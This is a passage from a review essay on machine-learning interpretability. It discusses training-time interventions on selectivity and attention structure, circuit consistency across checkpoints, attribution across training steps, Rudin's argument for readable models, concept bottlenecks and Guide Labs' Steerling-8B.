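Here m is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and r is its average activation on the other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Earlier researchers tested whether selective units matter by deleting them from trained networks, with conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos point out that several units may do the same job, so deleting one may have little effect. They add that deletion can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units, because it removes them only after the network has trained with them.

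They therefore intervened in training, by adding a term to the loss:

```
loss = ordinary loss − α · average selectivity
```

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In the image classifier ResNet18, a moderate penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% at α = 5. In a second network, a penalty did not improve accuracy, but Leavitt and Morcos could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. They also checked that the networks had not moved the selectivity into combinations of units.

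Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied why networks learn this selectivity if they can do without most of it. They examined the training of a larger classifier, ResNet-50. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. It fell again within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers. Deleting the most selective units from the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first epochs than later.

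The researchers then strongly penalized selectivity (α = −20) in the early and middle layers. Starting the penalty at the beginning of training lowered accuracy throughout, but starting it after one or five epochs made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in these layers of a finished network are a vestige of early training.

This seems to conflict with Leavitt and Morcos, who penalised selectivity from the start and still improved one network. The strength of the penalty probably explains the difference, since a penalty of α = −1, which had worked best for ResNet18, had little effect on ResNet-50 no matter when it began. When Ranadive and colleagues lifted the strong penalty after the first few epochs, the network recovered, though it took more than 20 epochs. "Vestige" therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that early selectivity was indispensable.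 They don't know how early selectivity helps, but they suspect that the network is close to linear at first, so later layers can use class information from earlier ones almost directly.

Biderman and colleagues use this case to warn against explaining a finished model by structures whose origin nobody has studied. The warning is fair for the early and middle layers, but not for the last ones, where deleting selective units did more damage than deleting random units throughout training. Deletion tests on finished networks had already shown that selective units in the earlier layers mattered less than random ones, but those tests could not show why the selective units were there.

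### Changing when a structure forms

Researchers had found that some attention heads in BERT specialise in grammatical relations. When BERT processes "ugly nests", for example, one head may link the noun to its adjective. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this pattern syntactic attention structure. They measured it by how often the best head for each relation gave its strongest attention to the right word.

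They also tested the model's grammar with 67,000 pairs of sentences. In one pair, the patients respect "themselves" in the correct sentence and "himself" in the incorrect one. The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

In ordinary training, the attention structure appeared abruptly between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and grammar scores jumped soon afterwards. This order fits the idea that the structure makes the grammar possible, but both could have a common cause.

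Evidence from finished models does not settle the matter. Deleting the specialised heads does more damage than deleting other heads, but removing a structure may cause harm even after it has lost its purpose, because it is still entangled with the rest of the network. Chen and colleagues also compared 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, which determine the starting weights, among other things. Models with more of the structure were not better at grammar.

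So they trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

```
loss = ordinary loss + λ · attention between grammatically related words
```

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

| Attention structure | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
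| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the researchers used a penalty to suppress the structure throughout training, grammar scores did not jump. When they suppressed it only briefly, it formed earlier than usual after they lifted the penalty. However they shifted the structure's timing, grammar scores jumped after it had appeared.

A single checkpoint could not have supported this causal claim. Deleting heads from a finished BERT tests whether a network that learned grammar with the structure in place can now manage without it. The claim is about whether grammar would have developed in the same way if the structure had been absent or late, and testing that requires another training run. (Olsson and colleagues' change to the architecture supports their claim about induction heads for the same reason.)

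Chen and colleagues' claim that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability seems too strong. A score of 67% is well above chance, and they acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. Promoting the structure did not improve grammar, and it made the loss much worse. The penalty may also have suppressed something closely related to the structure. This objection applies less to the timing results than to the constant suppression results, because the penalty had ended by the time the structure formed.

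When the researchers suppressed the structure with a penalty, the loss began to fall quickly at about 6,000 steps, apparently because the model had switched to a competing strategy of using more distant words instead of nearby grammatical links. If they lifted the penalty after this switch, the sharp rise in attention structure never occurred. Lifting it during the switch produced the worst models. Brief suppression gave an advantage that faded with longer training.

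### What one checkpoint reveals about others

An explanation of one checkpoint would be of little use if the model's mechanisms kept changing as training continued. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints each. They studied four simple tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are", in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

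At each checkpoint, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit of attention heads, MLP blocks and connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They tested each candidate by replacing the activations outside it with those from an input that called for a different answer.

The most closely studied task was supplying Mary's name at the end of a sentence in which John gives her a drink. The circuit for this task works in three steps. Some attention heads detect which name occurs twice, a second group directs attention away from that name, and a third group raises the probability of the other name or lowers that of the repeated one.

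The heads doing these jobs changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model performed as well as before. The three steps persisted. Once the circuit had formed, the groups of heads in the diagram of the finished circuit generally accounted for more than half the effect at each step, and more than 70% at the last. Larger models used much the same algorithm, with small differences in the types of head involved.

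Biderman and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to explain models by naming single neurons. Tigges and colleagues conclude that analyzing a finished model can be informative about earlier and later stages of its training, and sometimes about larger models.

This is the best support here for studying only one checkpoint, but it is limited. The researchers derived their tests from the finished circuit, so the tests could have missed a second algorithm running alongside the first. The tasks were easy enough for small models, and harder tasks may allow more ways to reach an answer. All the models came from one family with the same training data, which may be why they learned similar things at similar times. On a task about gendered pronouns, the parts of the circuit changed considerably even late in training.

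### Dividing an output among weights, examples and steps

Tigges and colleagues compared separate checkpoints. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the changes between checkpoints, by attributing parts of a model's output to its weights, training examples and training steps.

In each step, training moves every weight by a sum of small pushes from the training examples, including recent ones whose effect carries over, plus a push from weight decay. The method multiplies each push by how strongly the output responds to that weight during the step, and adds up the results:

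```
final output = output before training
             + Σ contribution(step, weight, training example)
             + Σ contribution(step, weight, weight decay)
```

This resembles integrated gradients, except that the weights move along their training path while the input stays the same. A researcher can add up the contributions by layer, by example or by stage of training.

For the small network's output on (1, 1, 1), the contributions are:

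| Stage of training | Through u | Through v | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, early data | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| First run, later data | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Second run, all data | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The total contribution of v is zero in both runs. Only the breakdown by stage shows that the first network once relied on x3.

The calculation reproduced every classification that three small trained networks made. In one of them, a transformer that learned modular addition, the scores suggested that the middle layers form a useful representation first and the outer layers then adapt to it. Eichin and colleagues tested this by copying the trained attention layer and part of the MLP block into a network whose other weights were random. The new network generalised within 200 steps, without the usual period of memorisation.

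They also applied the method to EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. MLP layers accounted for most of the fall in loss until about step 60,000, after which attention layers became more important. This result is less certain because the researchers had only 37 checkpoints and lacked the full training data. Instead of replaying the original updates, they made one update of their own at each checkpoint, using a similar mixture of text. The scores matched the effects of these updates almost perfectly, but the updates are only a small sample of what training might have done at those points.

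Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that an exact division of the output is also not a causal explanation. An example's contribution to one training run can differ from the effect of retraining without it. When tested against that effect, their scores did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, and none of the methods did well. Their method can also require a lot of computation.

### The case for studying only the finished model

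Most people who need to explain a model do not have its training history. Tigges and colleagues used Pythia because no other model family offered checkpoints for so many sizes and training set-ups. Chen and colleagues had to retrain BERT several times. A bank that licenses a loan model may receive no more than the final weights, but it still has to explain its decisions to applicants.

Researchers who study finished models can also reply that a model's output depends only on its weights and input, apart from any randomness added when it runs, so its training history makes no further difference. A complete account of the weights would therefore cover every input, however training produced those weights. If the small network scored loan applicants, each applicant would get the same score whichever training run had produced the network. A regulator who wants to know whether the network uses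 x3 doesn't need to know whether it used x3 earlier in training.

This reply is correct if the account is complete, but the explanations people can read leave out most of a large model. Training history can help fill the gaps. For example, mismatched training examples helped explain why Claude replied in Russian to English prompts.

A complete training record would also determine the model's outputs, because someone with the code, the data in order and the starting weights could in principle repeat the run and obtain the same model. No one could work out the training history from the weights alone, since more than one history can produce the same weights. In that sense the record contains more information than the weights, though it is a far less convenient way to find out what the model does.

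A description of a training procedure is less informative than a record of a particular run. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which models trained in the same way with different seeds developed different mechanisms, and sometimes fell into groups that handled unfamiliar inputs differently. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations also vary with the seed. Someone who knows only the procedure would have to examine the finished weights to find out which mechanism a model had learned.

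### Whether the study of training is post-hoc

Researchers use the label "post-hoc" in different ways. Kendiukhov contrasts developmental interpretability with "static, post-hoc analysis", and Biderman and colleagues also distinguish post-hoc work from the study of training. But Eichin and colleagues count attribution to the course of training as a post-hoc method.

Murdoch and colleagues require a post-hoc method to leave the trained model unchanged, which is a reasonable test of what counts as post-hoc. Tigges and colleagues' work qualifies because each checkpoint is a trained model, and they examined it without retraining it. Influence functions and ExPLAIND's scores also qualify, though they need more than the final weights. Chen and colleagues and Ranadive and colleagues changed the loss and trained new models, so their experiments do not qualify.

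An experiment on new training runs is evidence about an existing model only if that model developed in much the same way. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of training runs in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially. Chen and colleagues found the same abrupt rise in attention structure in all three of their ordinary runs, which gives some reason to think their findings apply to BERT.

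When developers have trained a model only once, its own checkpoints are better evidence. In the small network's first run, a single checkpoint saved just before the later data arrived would show that the network had relied on x3, because v would still be 0.5.

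## Can a model be explained if it was not trained to be explainable?

Leavitt and Morcos changed a network's loss to test whether it needed selective units. Developers could also change the loss to make a model easier to explain. Some researchers think this is the only reliable way to get an explanation, and that looking for one after ordinary training is a mistake.

### Rudin's case for readable models

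*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts and hospitals should use models people can read, such as short lists of rules, instead of black boxes with separate explanations. On this view, an explanation of a black box can never be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and people could use it instead. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, so users can't fully trust the explanation or the model.

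An explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS may not have used race itself. The surrogate "x2 and x3" has the same flaw because it uses x3 in place of x1.

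COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a machine-learning program found three rules that were about as accurate:

```
predict an arrest within two years if the person
    is male and aged 18 to 20, or
    is aged 21 to 23 and has 2 or 3 prior offences, or
    has more than 3 prior offences
otherwise predict no arrest
```

A judge can see at once that these rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A form with 130 entries is also easy to fill in wrongly. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake.

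Rudin holds that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data are tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The researchers gained more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data. Rudin therefore proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the model, and predicts that few black boxes would meet it.

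Rudin's case is strong for tabular data, although COMPAS is an odd example. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says it would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the obstacle is secrecy. The claim that every explanation must be partly wrong is too strong. "x3 has no effect on the output" is entirely true of the small network, even though the sentence could not replace the network. Rudin's argument applies to surrogates, which are meant to reproduce a whole model, but not to true statements about part of one.

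Nobody has a three-rule substitute for a language model, so Rudin's proposed ban would not apply to language models until someone built an interpretable one that performed as well.

### What ordinary training leaves out

The company Guide Labs is trying to build a language model that is trained to be explainable. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that post-hoc methods look for things that ordinary training never created. Training rewards a model for correct predictions, but not for having internal variables that match human ideas, treating some baseline input as containing no information, or giving reasons that match its computation. Guide Labs accepts that a post-hoc method may still succeed, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it will.

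Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform built on the company's model. Madsen and Adebayo, who co-wrote the paper, had already published criticisms of post-hoc methods, so their agreement with those criticisms is not independent support.

The paper sets five conditions for an explanation:

- **Nativeness:** The variables it refers to are part of the computation that produces the output.
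- **Agreement:** Its scores predict how the output will change when someone intervenes, within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** Training prepared the model for interventions of that kind.
- **Interpretation:** The description of each variable fits what the variable encodes.
- **Coverage:** The variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder.

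In symbols, agreement requires

```
|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ
```

where ξ is the tolerance. On the input (1, 1, 1), the small network's occlusion scores meet this condition exactly if people remove one feature at a time, but not if they remove x1 and x2 together. An explanation therefore has to state which interventions it covers.

Some networks that weren't trained to be explainable can still be explained in ways that pass such tests. When Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the neurons in their modular-addition network with formulas, the loss barely rose. This result contradicts the belief, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to one camp in the field, that only models designed to be explainable can be explained. But the network was tiny, and the researchers couldn't have known in advance that they would succeed.

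### Concept bottleneck models

One way to meet the conditions is to make a network predict named concepts first and base its output only on those predictions. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such networks to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, using 10 concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joints, and to identify 200 species of bird, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

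```
concepts   = g(input)
output     = f(concepts)
joint loss = output loss + λ · concept loss
```

Researchers can train g and f separately, train g first and then f on g's predictions, or train both together with the joint loss. Koh and colleagues compared all three methods with a standard network, and used linear probes to look for the concepts in the standard network. Lower numbers are better, and the X-ray errors are root-mean-square errors.

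| Network | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Bottleneck, concepts first | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Bottleneck, trained together | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network with probes | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck cost nothing on X-rays and at least 2.4 percentage points on birds. The probes' higher errors suggest that a standard network may not contain the concepts a post-hoc method is looking for, at least not in a form a linear probe can read. (Linear probes also missed the board in Othello-GPT until researchers relabelled the discs.)

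A bottleneck also makes a network's concept mistakes easy to correct. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can change that concept's value and the network will recompute the grade. Correcting some of these mistakes made the outputs substantially more accurate.

But a concept's value can encode information that its name doesn't indicate, a problem called leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Changing the variable would affect the output exactly as its score predicts, but the label would not show that gender is part of the reason.

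### How Steerling-8B divides an output

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model that applies this idea to text. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Guide Labs first built a list of concepts. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, had a language model tag each one, and grouped the 14 million different tags into 33,732 concepts. It then trained a smaller model to label the rest of the text.

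People checked a sample of the concepts by looking at the words most associated with each. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in only 55% of their responses. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, they rated the automatic labels 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for labels other people had written.

Steerling-8B's concept module sits between its last ordinary layer and its output. It divides the activations h into three parts:

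```
h     = k + u + r
score = W·k + W·u + W·r
```

Here k is the sum of the labelled concepts' directions, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The vector u is the same kind of sum, taken over about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model learns for itself. The remainder is r, and W is the list of output weights for one possible token. At each position, k includes the 32 most active labelled concepts and u the 128 most active unlabelled ones.

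Suppose h is (3, 4) and W is (2, 1), so the token's score is 10. If k is (2, 0) and u is (0, 3), then r is (1, 1), and the three contributions are 4, 3 and 3. If instead k is (0, 1) and u is (0, 0), then r is (3, 3), and the contributions are 1, 0 and 9, which also add up to 10.

The split is exact for any set of concepts because the remainder, r, is defined as whatever they leave out. A sparse autoencoder on an ordinary model's last layer would give an equally exact split if researchers counted its reconstruction error as the remainder. Any advantage Steerling-8B has comes from training the labelled concepts on labelled text and training the model to keep the remainder small, partly by randomly dropping some of it.

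The concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions after the main training and 89.3% after instruction training. Both figures include the unlabelled concepts, so they overstate how much of an output a person can interpret. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes the post-hoc method the company uses to name these unlabelled concepts, which is to look at the words each one promotes after the model is trained.

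Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients to attribute its output to input tokens. It learned to generate text by filling in masked tokens, so a mask is a baseline it saw in training, unlike the baselines researchers often have to use with other models. The intermediate points, which blend the mask with the actual token, are still unlike anything in its training.

It can also retrieve training passages that resemble an output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* states that these results show similarity, not influence. A passage could rank first even if removing it from the training data would not have changed the output.

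The company's own experience supports its validity condition. After the first stage of training, the split at the last layer was exact, but when researchers tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to earlier layers, about a third of the concepts they tried never became active, however strongly they pushed. This was apparently because training had never included such edits. In a comparison of two otherwise identical training runs, training on these edits raised the quality of steered text from 0.99 to 1.14 out of 2, and the strength of the intended concept from 1.21 to 1.24.

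### What the constraint costs

The concept module makes up only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Before instruction training, the model averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with a mean of 57.8 for six open models of similar size (range 48.2 to 67.3). After instruction training, it averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with a mean of 45.4 for five similar models (range 27.9 to 55.4). The gap therefore looks larger in the instruction-trained model, which is the version people would use (11.8 points, up from 6.2).

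These comparisons don't isolate how interpretability affects performance. Guide Labs reports that the other base models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and they were also trained on different data.

Its scaling experiments are better evidence, because they compared models with and without the concept module on the same data, over a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. The penalty showed no sign of growing with scale. The loss fell slightly faster in models with the module, but the researchers think this is partly an artefact, since the module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models. Concept detection improved with scale, as did the match between each labelled concept and the words it promotes. The experiments did not include an 8-billion-parameter comparison model without the module, so the penalty at that size is still uncertain.

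### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Guide Labs also argues that even a perfectly faithful post-hoc explanation is partly arbitrary, because training could have produced an equally accurate model with a different explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models with identical predictions had different feature attributions in more than a third of cases. Attributions differed systematically between tree-based and linear models under both SHAP and LIME. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) found that combining several models can reduce this inconsistency but does not solve the problem.

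For example, the rules "x1 and x2" and "x2 and x3" give the same output whenever x3 equals x1, but x1 gets credit only under the first. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) concludes for regulators that accuracy on recorded outcomes can't establish that an explanation is correct if it involves something unrecorded.

Still, an applicant who asks why a bank's model rejected them wants to know about that model. The explanation they get isn't false just because another model has a different one. The difference matters more if the bank presents the explanation as a fact about who repays loans, or as advice that will still hold after the model is updated.

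Readable models have the same problem, since two short lists of rules can be equally accurate and use different features. To address this, Guide Labs fixes the list of concepts and the baseline before training, so every run gives explanations in the same terms. This makes the explanations easier to compare, but different runs still produce different weights. For the same answer, the explanation could attribute the result to "tax law" in one run and "accounting" in another.

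### Replies to the objection

Most people who need to explain a model have no control over how it was trained. Madsen and colleagues point out that companies assessing loans and insurance risks often lack the expertise to build their own interpretable networks, so they use standard models and explain them afterwards. An investigator who wants to know why a widely used chatbot gave dangerous advice has to study that chatbot, even though other models, such as Steerling-8B, were trained to be interpretable.

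Models designed to be interpretable are often only partly interpretable. Madsen and colleagues give the example of attention in older language networks. The attention weights measure how much each internal representation contributes. An earlier part of the network had already mixed information from different words, so a large weight at one position did not mean the word there was important, although researchers had read the weights that way.

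Steerling-8B has a similar limit. Its split covers only the last step. Ordinary transformer layers compute the concepts, and Guide Labs does not claim that the whole model is understandable. If the model added 36 and 59, the split might show that concepts related to arithmetic raised the score of "95". It would not show whether the model used separate paths for the rough size and the last digit, as Anthropic found in Claude. Researchers would have to look for such paths with the same tools they use on any other model.

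Oh challenges the demand for a guarantee, but only for supervised models used in science, not for systems that generate text. Philosophers distinguish beliefs justified by reasons a person can state from beliefs justified by the reliability of the process that produced them. Oh argues that people trust experts largely for their reliability, and that post-hoc explanations can earn trust in the same way. For example, attribution scores from a diagnostic model might suggest a biological mechanism, which researchers could then check against other evidence.

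If the mechanism passes, the result supports a claim about the disease, but it doesn't show that the model relied on that mechanism. To justify a claim about the model, researchers have to intervene on it and check whether the explanation predicted the result, which is Guide Labs' agreement condition. Oh's defence and the Guide Labs argument both allow an explanation to be incomplete, and they differ mainly on whether training has to prepare the model to be explained.

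A less demanding option lies between the two. Madsen and colleagues describe work in which researchers trained standard language models on inputs with parts missing, so that inputs with words removed later would resemble the training data. This addresses the validity condition for input attribution without a list of concepts or a new architecture, but it requires further training.

### A fair comparison

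A larger test could build on Koh and colleagues' comparison of bottlenecks with probes. Researchers would train three kinds of language model with the same size, data and amount of computation: an ordinary one, one also trained on inputs with missing parts, and one with a concept module. They would train several copies of each kind from different random starting weights.

The post-hoc methods should get the same labelled text as the concept module. Otherwise, the module might score better only because it had more information about what people mean by each concept. Each explanation would have to predict, before anyone ran the model, what would happen after someone removed a passage or suppressed a concept, including kinds of edits that were absent from every model's training. Unlabelled concepts shouldn't count towards the score, since a person can't read them.

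If probes on the ordinary models predicted these edits about as well as the concept module did, most of the benefit would come from the labels, and developers could keep training models as they do now. Developers of models for high-stakes decisions would have little excuse for leaving the module out if it predicted the edits much better than the probes, lowered benchmark scores only slightly, and gave similar explanations across its copies.
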